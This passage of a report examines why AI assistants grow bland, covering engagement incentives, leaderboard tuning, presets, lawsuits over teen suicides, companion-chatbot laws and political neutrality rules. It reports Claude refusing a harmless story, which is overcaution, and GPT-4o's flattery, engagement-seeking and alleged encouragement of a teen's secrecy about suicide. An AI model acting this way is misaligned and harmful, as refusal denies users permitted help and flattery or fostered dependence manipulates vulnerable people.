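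Sixteen years after Siri's debut, ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, was swearing at people who hadn't chosen a rude preset, which suggests that commerce doesn't always make assistants blander. Nobody in these reports measured how often it swore, so the increase might be small. Barlow liked the swearing and an Australian user found it more natural, but another user thought it a bit excessive at first.

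In 2026, the complaint about Claude was that it had too many opinions. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) wrote that newer models such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 preached and pushed back more than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Claude refused to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. In a small, self-selected poll of 168 readers, 36% agreed that Claude had become far too preachy and 39% had noticed no problem. When Grush tried the same prompts in a new conversation, Sonnet 5 wrote the story without comment, so at least some of the pushback was due to chance. If the newer models are more opinionated, they have become less bland but also less pleasant to use.

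### Charm also sells

A likable assistant gives people a reason to come back. When a user wrote that ChatGPT's most distinguishing characteristic was its humanity, Altman agreed. Fortune wrote that GPT-4o had probably become so flattering in April 2025 because OpenAI was optimizing it for engagement. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that OpenAI had been testing personalities on different groups of users, and compared the result to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then annoyed Coca-Cola's customers. Both were inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company. OpenAI did confirm that it rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, but that isn't the same as rewarding it for the time people spend in the app.

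The teasers that OpenAI removed in March 2026 also look like a product of this pressure. Ending a reply with a hint of three more things the user ought to know encourages the user to send another message. OpenAI hasn't explained how the teasers arose.

Public leaderboards reward an appealing manner more directly. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, a different, experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena, and some users noticed that the two didn't sound alike. Outsiders could no longer run the Arena version, but the site had published a set of its answers, so Findeis and colleagues compared them with the public version's answers to the same prompts.

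The Arena version scored 0.95 out of a possible 1 for enthusiasm relative to the public version, so it must have been more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. It scored 0.97 for wordiness, 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for engaging actively with the user. It was also less formal (−0.37).

The Arena version's length and formatting probably won it more votes than its enthusiasm did, since Arena voters reward those two traits most and enthusiasm isn't among the top five. Voters also marked down answers that were evasive (−0.07), admitted uncertainty (−0.05) or refused the request (−0.05). Companies that want to climb the ranking therefore have a reason to make their models talkative and confident-sounding, which works against blandness. The site has since reduced the advantage by adjusting its rankings for formatting and sentiment.

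The comparison can't show why Meta gave the public a plainer version than the one Arena visitors voted on. Meta may have expected developers to build their own products on the model and add their own tone.

### Presets and the people who never open the settings

Presets would let a company keep a plain default and still offer charm to users who want it. In 2010, Siri's founders hoped to sell or give away personality "packs" that would make Siri sweeter or sassier. Altman called more customization "the real solution" during the protest over GPT-5. ChatGPT's early presets were Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and in November 2025 OpenAI added options such as Professional, Candid and Quirky. A month later it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

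OpenAI has published little about who uses these options. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* repeats the best figure, which is that 2.5% of responses came from Nerdy. ChatGPT had seven presets at the time, including Nerdy. If all seven were equally popular, which is only a guess, they would together have produced 17.5% of responses, leaving more than four fifths to the default. The 2.5% figure counts responses, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

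The default therefore determines what most people think an assistant is like. To change it, people have to know that the settings exist and have some idea of what to ask for, and someone who has only used the plain version may not realize that a funnier one is available. Some choices also require a paid plan, at least at first. Only paying users got GPT-4o back in 2025, and OpenAI gave the new personalization features that came with GPT-5.5 to paid plans first.

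Even people who choose a preset can lose it, as Nerdy's users did, and every preset changes when the model underneath it does. A free user who picked Friendly in November 2025 and kept it would have had it on six successive default models by October 2026, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Luna. For someone attached to a particular model, a preset whose name fits that model's personality may be a poor substitute. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Friendly had been available for three months, but people were still choosing GPT-4o every day.

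## Legal pressure on human-like assistants

Companies have also changed their assistants because of regulators and lawsuits. Apart from US federal rules on political neutrality, few laws concern how a chatbot expresses itself. Most legal action is about personal data, children or deaths. It can still affect personality, because a company can reduce its legal risk by making its assistant act less like a friend.

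### Italy's order against Replika

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered a block on Replika, an app where users create a virtual companion that can serve as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, and an update that month abruptly removed erotic roleplay. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost the feature too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection.

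In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the US company that runs Replika, €5 million. It found that on the day of the order Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way of checking users' ages, although the company said it excluded minors. The age checks Luka added later were still deficient. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, lists the articles of EU law behind the decision. They cover lawful processing, transparency and data protection by design, and none regulates affection or erotic talk. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine.

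Luka could probably have met these requirements and still kept erotic roleplay for adults by improving its paperwork and adding a working age check. The Italian order may not have been its only reason for the update, but if it was the main one, adults everywhere lost a trait that many had paid for because of a dispute over data and minors in one country. In March 2023 Luka restored erotic roleplay for people who had joined before February 1, but newer users still had the tamer version.

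### Garcia and the question of what counts as a product

Under strict liability, a form of product liability law, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In October 2024 Megan Garcia used this theory against Character.AI, a service where people chat with characters that they or others have made up. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14 after allegedly becoming obsessed with its chatbots. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed consumer product and inherently dangerous to users.

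Character.AI replied that it was software, not a tangible good. In a court filing reproduced in slides from George Mason University (2026), it also compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. It argued that Garcia was really complaining about speech, which the First Amendment protects, and that product liability law doesn't apply to services or ideas.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas expressed in it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025). Futurism reports that she also wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The ruling allowed Garcia to pursue the remaining claims without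 deciding whether the app was defective.

Design and ideas are hard to separate in a personality. A missing age check is clearly design. Affection looks like expression because it appears only in the words of a conversation, but a company may have trained the model to be affectionate or asked for affection in the system prompt before the user typed anything. On Character.AI, the user may have written the character's description, which makes the question harder. If courts treat a tendency to flatter as design and each flattering sentence as speech, a company could be liable for the tendency even though the sentences are the only evidence of it.

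Garcia's case won't resolve this because she reached a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google in January 2026. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that these defendants had also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

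### The argument against GPT-4o, element by element

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and urged him to keep his intentions secret.

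Their full theory appears in the *First Amended Complaint* from Edelson PC, the family's law firm. It alleges that OpenAI designed five features of GPT-4o to make people dependent: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy, sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed the user's emotions, a persistent push to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability. The mannerisms and the push to continue are clearly matters of personality, while availability is not.

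To win on strict liability, the Raines have to show that ChatGPT is a product and that it was defective when it left OpenAI's control. California law offers two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The Raines argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to win a child's trust and then encourage self-harm, or expect its safeguards to weaken over a long conversation. Under the second, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines point to a safer alternative that OpenAI had already used, which was to refuse outright to discuss self-harm.

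The family must also show that the design was a substantial factor in the death. The complaint attributes this to attachment, alleging that ChatGPT first cultivated an intimate relationship with Adam and then gave him encouragement and instructions. Separate claims allege that OpenAI failed to warn families about the danger of dependence and was negligent. To prove negligence, the family must show that OpenAI owed its users reasonable care and fell short of it, for example by cutting safety testing to launch sooner.

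Much of the complaint concerns written rules rather than tone. The Raines say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced its rule of refusing conversations about self-harm with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never leave the conversation. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The Raines contrast this with requests for copyrighted material, which ChatGPT blocked automatically.

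The family says a reasonable company would have had consistent safety rules, thorough testing, hard stops in conversations about suicide, age verification and parental controls. The list doesn't include a less friendly default, so OpenAI could adopt every item and keep ChatGPT just as warm about music or homework. But the complaint also describes warmth as part of the defect, so a company's lawyers might well think a future plaintiff could use a friendly manner against it.

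OpenAI disputes liability. In its answer, it said Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*), which challenges the claim that he used ChatGPT in a foreseeable way. In the wider litigation, OpenAI has challenged the claim that ChatGPT is a product by calling it "a software-based service" (National Law Review). Conway's ruling doesn't bind California's courts.

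### The lawsuits in late 2026

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). According to Tech Justice Law's page on *Lacey v. OpenAI*, OpenAI designed the model to mirror emotions, ask follow-up questions that prolonged use, and respond with affection, flattery and empathy. OpenAI had partly rolled back the same model for flattery in April 2025.

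On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 12 cases, including Raine, so that one court could manage them together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order doesn't address whether GPT-4o was defective. In April, a federal judge made another procedural ruling, refusing to pause or dismiss a separate suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother. Courthouse News reported that OpenAI had called the suit too similar to a case in state court.

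The number of plaintiffs grew sharply in the fall. On October 14, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI. Many of their accusations resemble those states had made against Meta over social media, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Google also faces a product liability claim over a 13-year-old's use of its Gemini assistant on a school laptop (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). The grouped cases were still under way as of December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

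Recent social media verdicts are the best sign of how juries might respond. On March 25, 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who blamed the design for addiction and mental health problems. A day earlier, New Mexico had won $375 million in penalties from Meta under a consumer protection law. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) treats the verdicts as a guide to a case against OpenAI. They show that a claim about design can succeed without a defective physical object. But a feed of other users' posts differs from a chatbot that writes the words itself, and neither jury had to decide whether friendliness can be a defect.

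### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Character.AI made the larger change. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers that was less likely to produce romantic content. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25. Teenagers could still make things such as stories and videos on the service, and adults kept open-ended chat. The company mainly took conversations away from minors rather than making its characters plainer for them.

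Adults had complained about blander characters well before that. In 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*, users described a sudden change in June 2024, four months before Garcia's suit. One used to choose between several versions of Astarion, a character from the game Baldur's Gate, and now found them interchangeable. Another couldn't get a character from a fighting game to fight. Several blamed the content filter, even though they weren't using the site for erotic roleplay. Character.AI said it had made no major changes, but that some users might have encountered a test version. If the flattening was real, lawsuits can't explain all of it. A filter enforcing the company's own ban on pornography could have had some of the same effects.

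OpenAI's changes are harder to interpret. After the Raines sued, the company announced parental controls and a council to advise on well-being. In September 2025 it said it would estimate users' ages, default to an under-18 version when unsure, and train that version not to flirt. On October 14 Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". In the same post, which the Raines' complaint reproduces, he promised a new version in a few weeks that could act more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that.

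Altman's post is the clearest admission by a company that protecting vulnerable people had made an assistant less pleasant for others. He cited mental health, not the lawsuit, but wrote the post seven weeks after the Raines sued, so the two motives are hard to separate. The Raines deny that OpenAI ever made ChatGPT restrictive. They say it had not restored the old refusal rule, and that the parental controls were optional and easy to bypass. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had made ChatGPT's tone more guarded without adding the hard stops the family wanted.

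The promised return of GPT-4o's manner is also doubtful. GPT-5.1, released four weeks after the post, tested as less friendly than GPT-4o. Most of the warmth returned only with GPT-5.3 in March 2026, a month after the San Francisco judge grouped the lawsuits. OpenAI probably would not have made ChatGPT friendlier at that point if fear of liability were the main influence on its tone. It did retire GPT-4o that February, after giving notice in the same week as the hearing on grouping the cases, but it said this was because few people still used the model.

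### What the companion-chatbot laws require

Legislators have been more specific than courts. New York and California were the first US states to regulate companion chatbots in general, and both laws mostly require notices and plans for emergencies. Washington's newer law and China's national rules regulate more of how a chatbot behaves toward users. The table compares the main duties these laws and rules impose.

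| Law | In force from | Notices | Suicide and self-harm | Rules that reach manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | November 5, 2025 | Not a human: at the start and every three hours | Detect and refer to crisis services | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | AI notice if users could be misled; break reminder every three hours for known minors | Published protocol with referral to crisis services | Limits on sexual content for known minors |
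| China, interim measures | July 15, 2026 | AI notice; reminder after two hours of use | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Limits on fostering dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Repeated AI notices, more often for minors | Protocol with referral to crisis services | For minors, no manipulative techniques such as excessive praise to create attachment |

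The New York and California duties barely affect an assistant's personality. A chatbot could joke with a teenager for three hours, say that it isn't human and suggest a break, and then carry on joking. The notice may matter to someone in a long roleplay because it interrupts the illusion of talking to a person. A suicide protocol changes the assistant's behavior much more, but only in conversations where the subject comes up.

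The laws differ more in enforcement. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and from July 2027 it also requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A right to sue lets many more people test in court what the law means, so California's milder wording may make companies more cautious than New York's does.

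California considered regulating how chatbots talk to people more directly. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. A second bill, AB 1064, came close to banning sycophancy toward children. It would have kept them from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they could end up barring minors from these products altogether.

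Washington's law comes closest to reviving the idea. It targets chatbots that imitate a romantic partner to a minor, act hurt when the minor wants to leave, or use excessive praise to create attachment. These are particular uses of warmth, so an assistant could still congratulate a student on a good essay. But "excessive" is a matter of judgment. A company unsure where the limit lies might train the model to praise minors less often, or to praise everyone less if it can't tell who is a minor. Oregon passed a companion-chatbot law the same year, and both laws take effect in January 2027.

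China's rules address human-like services as a category. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered products that simulate human personality and communicate emotionally with users. It prohibited providers from designing them to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This covers more of a chatbot's manner than any of the US laws in the table, because a regulator could see ordinary charm as a means of inducing dependence. The rules don't ban charm, however, and the draft encouraged some uses, such as companionship for the elderly. Whether the rules make Chinese chatbots blander will depend largely on how officials interpret a provider's goals.

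### Cautious compliance

None of the US laws in the table requires a company to make its assistant dull for adults, but they can still have that effect in two ways. One is through the definitions that decide who has to comply. New York's law applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A company that removed the unprompted questions might no longer be covered. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, including through human-like features. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could plausibly qualify because of its warmth and memory, whereas one that only answered factual questions would not.

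This incentive is probably weak on its own, because complying with a notice rule costs much less than redesigning a popular product. It would be stronger for a company that also worried about lawsuits like the Raines', because the features that bring an assistant under the statutes are largely the ones the family calls defects.

Uncertainty about age can also make assistants blander for adults. SB 243's special duties apply to users a company knows to be minors, but a company may prefer to act on a guess. Suppose 5% of an assistant's million users are under 18, and its age estimator correctly flags 95% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of adults (all invented figures). The plainer version would then go to 47,500 minors and 95,000 adults, so two thirds of its users would be adults. An estimator that flagged fewer adults would miss more minors, and missing a minor is the more dangerous mistake,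 both for the child and for the company's legal position. Adults could prove their age, but some would rather use a duller assistant than show a company their ID.

In the known cases, companies seem to have acted out of caution more than under direct legal orders. Data protection law didn't require Luka to remove erotic roleplay for Americans, and SB 243, which Newsom signed 16 days before Character.AI's announcement, didn't require anyone to end open-ended chat for teenagers. It would be unfair to call Character.AI's decision an overreaction, because the company faced several lawsuits over deaths and serious harm and could reasonably doubt that the law's three-hourly reminders would prevent more harm.

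A company can respond to legal pressure by restricting one kind of content, one age group or the whole product. Restricting the whole product is tempting, as it is after public failures, and it may also be the easiest choice to defend in court. Adults are most likely to get a blander assistant when a company has a single default for everyone and can't reliably tell adults from minors.

### The case for protecting children and people in crisis

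The strongest reason for these rules is that the people they protect have difficulty protecting themselves. Setzer was 14, Habib was 15 and Raine was 16. A child may know that a chatbot isn't human and still respond to its affection as if it were a friend's, and parents can't easily monitor private conversations that last for hours. According to the complaint, Raine sent more than 300 messages in a single day during his final weeks. Few parents would accept a stranger having that much contact with their child without any duty to respond to talk of suicide.

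Voluntary measures also have a poor record in these accounts. Replika said it excluded minors but had no way to check ages. If the Raines are right, OpenAI's system detected signs of danger hundreds of times but wasn't set up to bring in another person. Laws that require a suicide protocol address that failure directly, and they take almost nothing away from users who want a funny or opinionated assistant.

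In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT before they died by suicide. The estimate suggests how many people in crisis an assistant may be able to reach, and so how much a better response could matter. It doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these deaths. Most of these people might have died anyway, and the estimate leaves out anyone whom a conversation helped.

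Rules against warmth itself are harder to justify. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher who studies companion chatbots, told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't necessarily a problem and can give people a sense of security and support. He thinks the risk is that users become vulnerable to whatever the company does next. A regulator worried about that risk might do more good by making companies give notice before they change a companion than by banning warmth.

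Some of the alleged harm also has little to do with a friendly tone. Habib's lawyers say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. An assistant could do that in a neutral tone, so a rule against flattery or affection wouldn't prevent it.

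## Opinions, neutrality and hidden value judgments

Some of the blandness that users complain about comes from company policy. GPT-4 stopped answering most opinion-poll questions in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have written rules about when an assistant may take a side. The US government has made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Critics argue that a neutral manner also rests on value judgments and makes them harder to notice.

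### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) has different rules for facts, tastes and moral questions. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should follow the evidence. If a user who likes anchovy ice cream asks for its opinion, it should chat casually and respect the user's taste. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so the assistant should clearly call slavery and genocide wrong.

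OpenAI also tries to keep this reticence from turning into evasion. The assistant shouldn't hedge when there is no serious opposing view, for example on whether tall people may play sports. It also shouldn't avoid a topic just because people argue about it, since OpenAI considers such a refusal "itself a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo. When asked, it should argue for almost any position, including that Stalin was a good leader. ChatGPT can therefore write opinionated prose, as long as it doesn't present the opinions as its own.

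OpenAI has updated the document since then, most recently in August 2026. In its summaries of the updates, OpenAI describes new guidance on teenagers and on questions with false premises, but no change to the rules on political opinion.

Anthropic's rules are similar. According to Fortune (2025), the company rewrote Claude's system prompt to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own. A later prompt, for Opus 5, lets Claude keep its views on contested political topics to itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at their job. The comparison suits a policy of reticence, because a librarian, for example, can have firm political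 views without sharing them at work.

Models don't always follow such rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per clause, so it can't show how well the models follow any single rule, such as the one on moral questions.

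### How the Model Spec changed

The first edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviors. The February 2025 edition allowed most persuasion on request. If a user says that taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change their mind, it should now make the case for taxes, and replying that it isn't there to convince anyone would break the rules.

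OpenAI left most of the text on opinions unchanged between February and October 2025 but made several additions. One requires the assistant to describe less mainstream traditions and institutions respectfully and in context. Its example is the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The assistant should not recommend replacing jirgas with modern courts, but it may report that some of their rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds.

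Another addition lets the assistant explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but not condemn it wholesale or try to talk the user out of it. OpenAI also barred the assistant in ChatGPT from letting outside customization introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions, though developers who build on its models can still have them argue for one side.

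Not all of these changes make the assistant blander. In the October edition, a new introduction to the chapter on honesty describes an assistant that isn't afraid to disagree with the user. OpenAI seems to want an assistant that will tell people they are wrong about a fact or a plan but won't tell them how to vote.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Woke" is mostly a critics' word for left-wing views on subjects such as race and gender. The order covers language models that federal agencies buy, not the assistants people use at home. In December 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, explained how to apply it.

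OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their internal policies and also told them to review existing contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own purchases, noting that all new solicitations and orders for language models must include both principles.

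The principles can conflict when an accurate answer helps one party. They also require someone to decide what counts as a dogma. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall objected that the administration's effort did not yet explain how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Until better tools exist, Hall wrote, technology executives in effect choose the models' ideological direction.

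The order could still affect consumers if a company trains one model for both markets. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic's training rewards answers the company considers neutral, which can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The article takes this as a sign that Anthropic was already adapting Claude to political demands in the US in 2025. The line alone doesn't prove that, because a company correcting a real left-wing slant might also reward it.

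### Two measurements of political slant

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of how evenly models respond to political questions. Fortune reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude's high score is no surprise, because Anthropic had trained it toward the company's own idea of neutrality. But the test doesn't seem to have been rigged in Claude's favor, since two competitors scored higher.

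*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the US rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

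Google did well on both measures, but xAI did well on only one. The public saw its models as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant, even though the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Its Grok 4 later scored near the top of Anthropic's test. The studies used different models, so Grok may have changed in between. They also measured different things. A model could treat requests from the left and the right alike and still strike most readers as left-leaning.

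Westwood and colleagues then told the models to take a neutral stance. People found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the models, although this willingness rose only modestly among Republicans. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". People complain about much the same cautious vocabulary when they call an assistant bland, but many users seem to prefer it, at least on politics.

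If people trust an answer more because it sounds balanced, they may also be less likely to notice what it leaves out. Hall acknowledges that the answers users see as neutral may not be the factually correct ones.

### The decisions behind a balanced answer

The argument that neutrality hides values doesn't depend on a secret agenda, because someone has to decide which questions count as contested before an assistant can sound neutral. OpenAI counts euthanasia and higher taxes on the wealthy as contested, but not slavery. That division depends on time and place, though few people today would object to it. Americans in 1850 were bitterly divided over slavery, and an assistant built then to stay out of public disputes might have offered arguments on both sides.

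Someone also has to decide which views an assistant should present. OpenAI tells its models to give each position space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria can conflict, as when most people believe something for which there is little evidence, and the rule doesn't specify which should then count for more. Aiming for the middle doesn't avoid the choice. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderate views are themselves a political position, and that taking no position implicitly favors the stronger side.

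A third decision concerns tone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer begins with "Absolutely!" and ends by asking about the user's plans. OpenAI rejects a longer answer that recommends reflecting on the nation's history and its marginalized communities, calling the emphasis heavy-handed. That is probably right for someone who only wanted reassurance, but OpenAI is still treating celebration as the normal attitude and criticism as something the user has to ask for.

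The last part of the argument, that users can't see these decisions, is only partly true, because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes its constitution and many of its prompts. But few people read these documents, and an answer doesn't include the reason for treating a question as open. The problem is worse in products that other companies build with these models. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to oppose affirmative action, and it answers a user's question with a flat no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

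These points show that no answer to a political question is free of values, but not that a balanced answer is as slanted as a one-sided one. Fisher and colleagues, who think true neutrality is impossible, cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An answer that gives two sides of the euthanasia debate may leave out a third, but it still gives readers more to consider than a verdict would. The most serious part of the complaint is about disclosure, which a company could improve without making its assistant more opinionated.

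### A fact, a moral dispute and a matter of taste

The argument is weakest for settled facts. When an assistant says that some ants farm fungi, someone has decided that the evidence is good enough, but anyone can check that decision. Facts are harder to handle when they divide people politically. Fisher and colleagues propose a decision tree for choosing how neutral an answer should be, but admit that it is hard to apply to the question of whether human activity causes climate change. Presenting the two sides as equals would mislead people about the evidence. In such cases accuracy should come before balance, even if some users then think the assistant is biased. Hall suspects that many might, and plans to test whether people see even a just-the-facts tone as slanted.

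The death penalty is a better test, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which values matter most. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the US should abolish it, because doing so "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and users saw it as left-leaning. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus and the states remained divided.

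The Google answer is fairer, but it still contains a value judgment. By describing the division among US states, it presents the death penalty as an open question. A European reader whose country abolished it decades ago might find that as strange as an American would find a balanced answer about slavery. Despite these hidden judgments, there is a case for reticence on questions like this, because evidence alone can't settle the dispute.

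An assistant can say that anchovy ice cream sounds disgusting without threatening anyone's political independence, and OpenAI's rules leave room for casual conversation about it. If the assistant listed the advantages and disadvantages of anchovies instead, it would be applying a rule meant for politics to a matter of taste, where the rule has no purpose.

OpenAI's examples call for balance even on everyday choices. Asked whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the assistant should give the case for each and then offer more information. OpenAI worries that a moralistic answer might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder. But someone who asks a knowledgeable friend this question usually wants a recommendation, and a friend could give one without moralizing. Users who miss an assistant's opinions may miss this kind of advice more than its views on taxation.

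### Siri and the word "feminism"

Apple had a similar policy for Siri years before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 a former contractor who had checked Siri's responses leaked internal Apple documents to The Guardian. According to MacSurfer, guidelines last updated in June 2018 advised developers to handle sensitive topics in one of three ways: "don't engage", "deflect" or "inform". Apple rewrote Siri's replies so that Siri would support equality but never use the word "feminism", even when asked about it directly. City AM's *Apple rewrote Siri to ‘deflect’ feminism and #MeToo questions* quotes the instruction that Siri "should be guarded when dealing with potentially controversial content".

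Google and Apple made different choices about how their assistants should answer when asked if they were feminists. Google's said it was a strong believer in equality and so "definitely" considered itself one, while Siri replied, "It seems to me that all humans should be treated equally" (We Hunted the Mammoth, *Apple’s Siri programmed to deflect questions about feminism with carefully evasive answers*, 2019).

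The two companies had their assistants express almost the same belief but disagreed about a label. Apple treated "feminist" as contested and equality as common ground, which is the kind of decision that the argument about hidden values describes. The decision may have been reasonable, because people use "feminist" in different ways and some who believe in equality reject the word. But Siri's answer was still an opinion, even though Apple's guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo* (2019), held that "in nearly all cases, Siri doesn't have a point of view".

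The Mac Observer's *Siri Script Rewritten to Deflect Feminism Questions* quotes Apple as saying that its approach was to be factual and inclusive "rather than offer opinions". But Siri's manner also conveyed attitudes that a list of sensitive topics wouldn't catch. The Conversation describes an assistant with a female persona that responded flirtatiously, often in sexualized phrases, and notes that Apple's guidelines for those comebacks are unknown. An assistant that avoids the word "feminism" but flirts with its users isn't neutral about women, even if it never states an opinion about them.

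### Why an assistant might keep quiet

The best reason for an assistant to be reticent is that so many people use the same one. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's billion weekly users asked it about euthanasia over a year, and it gave them all the same verdict, ten million people would get that verdict. If it changed the minds of one in a hundred of them, 100,000 people would hold a different view because of one company's training decisions. (Both rates are invented.) Newspaper columnists influence people too, but their readers can find another columnist who disagrees, whereas many people use only one assistant.

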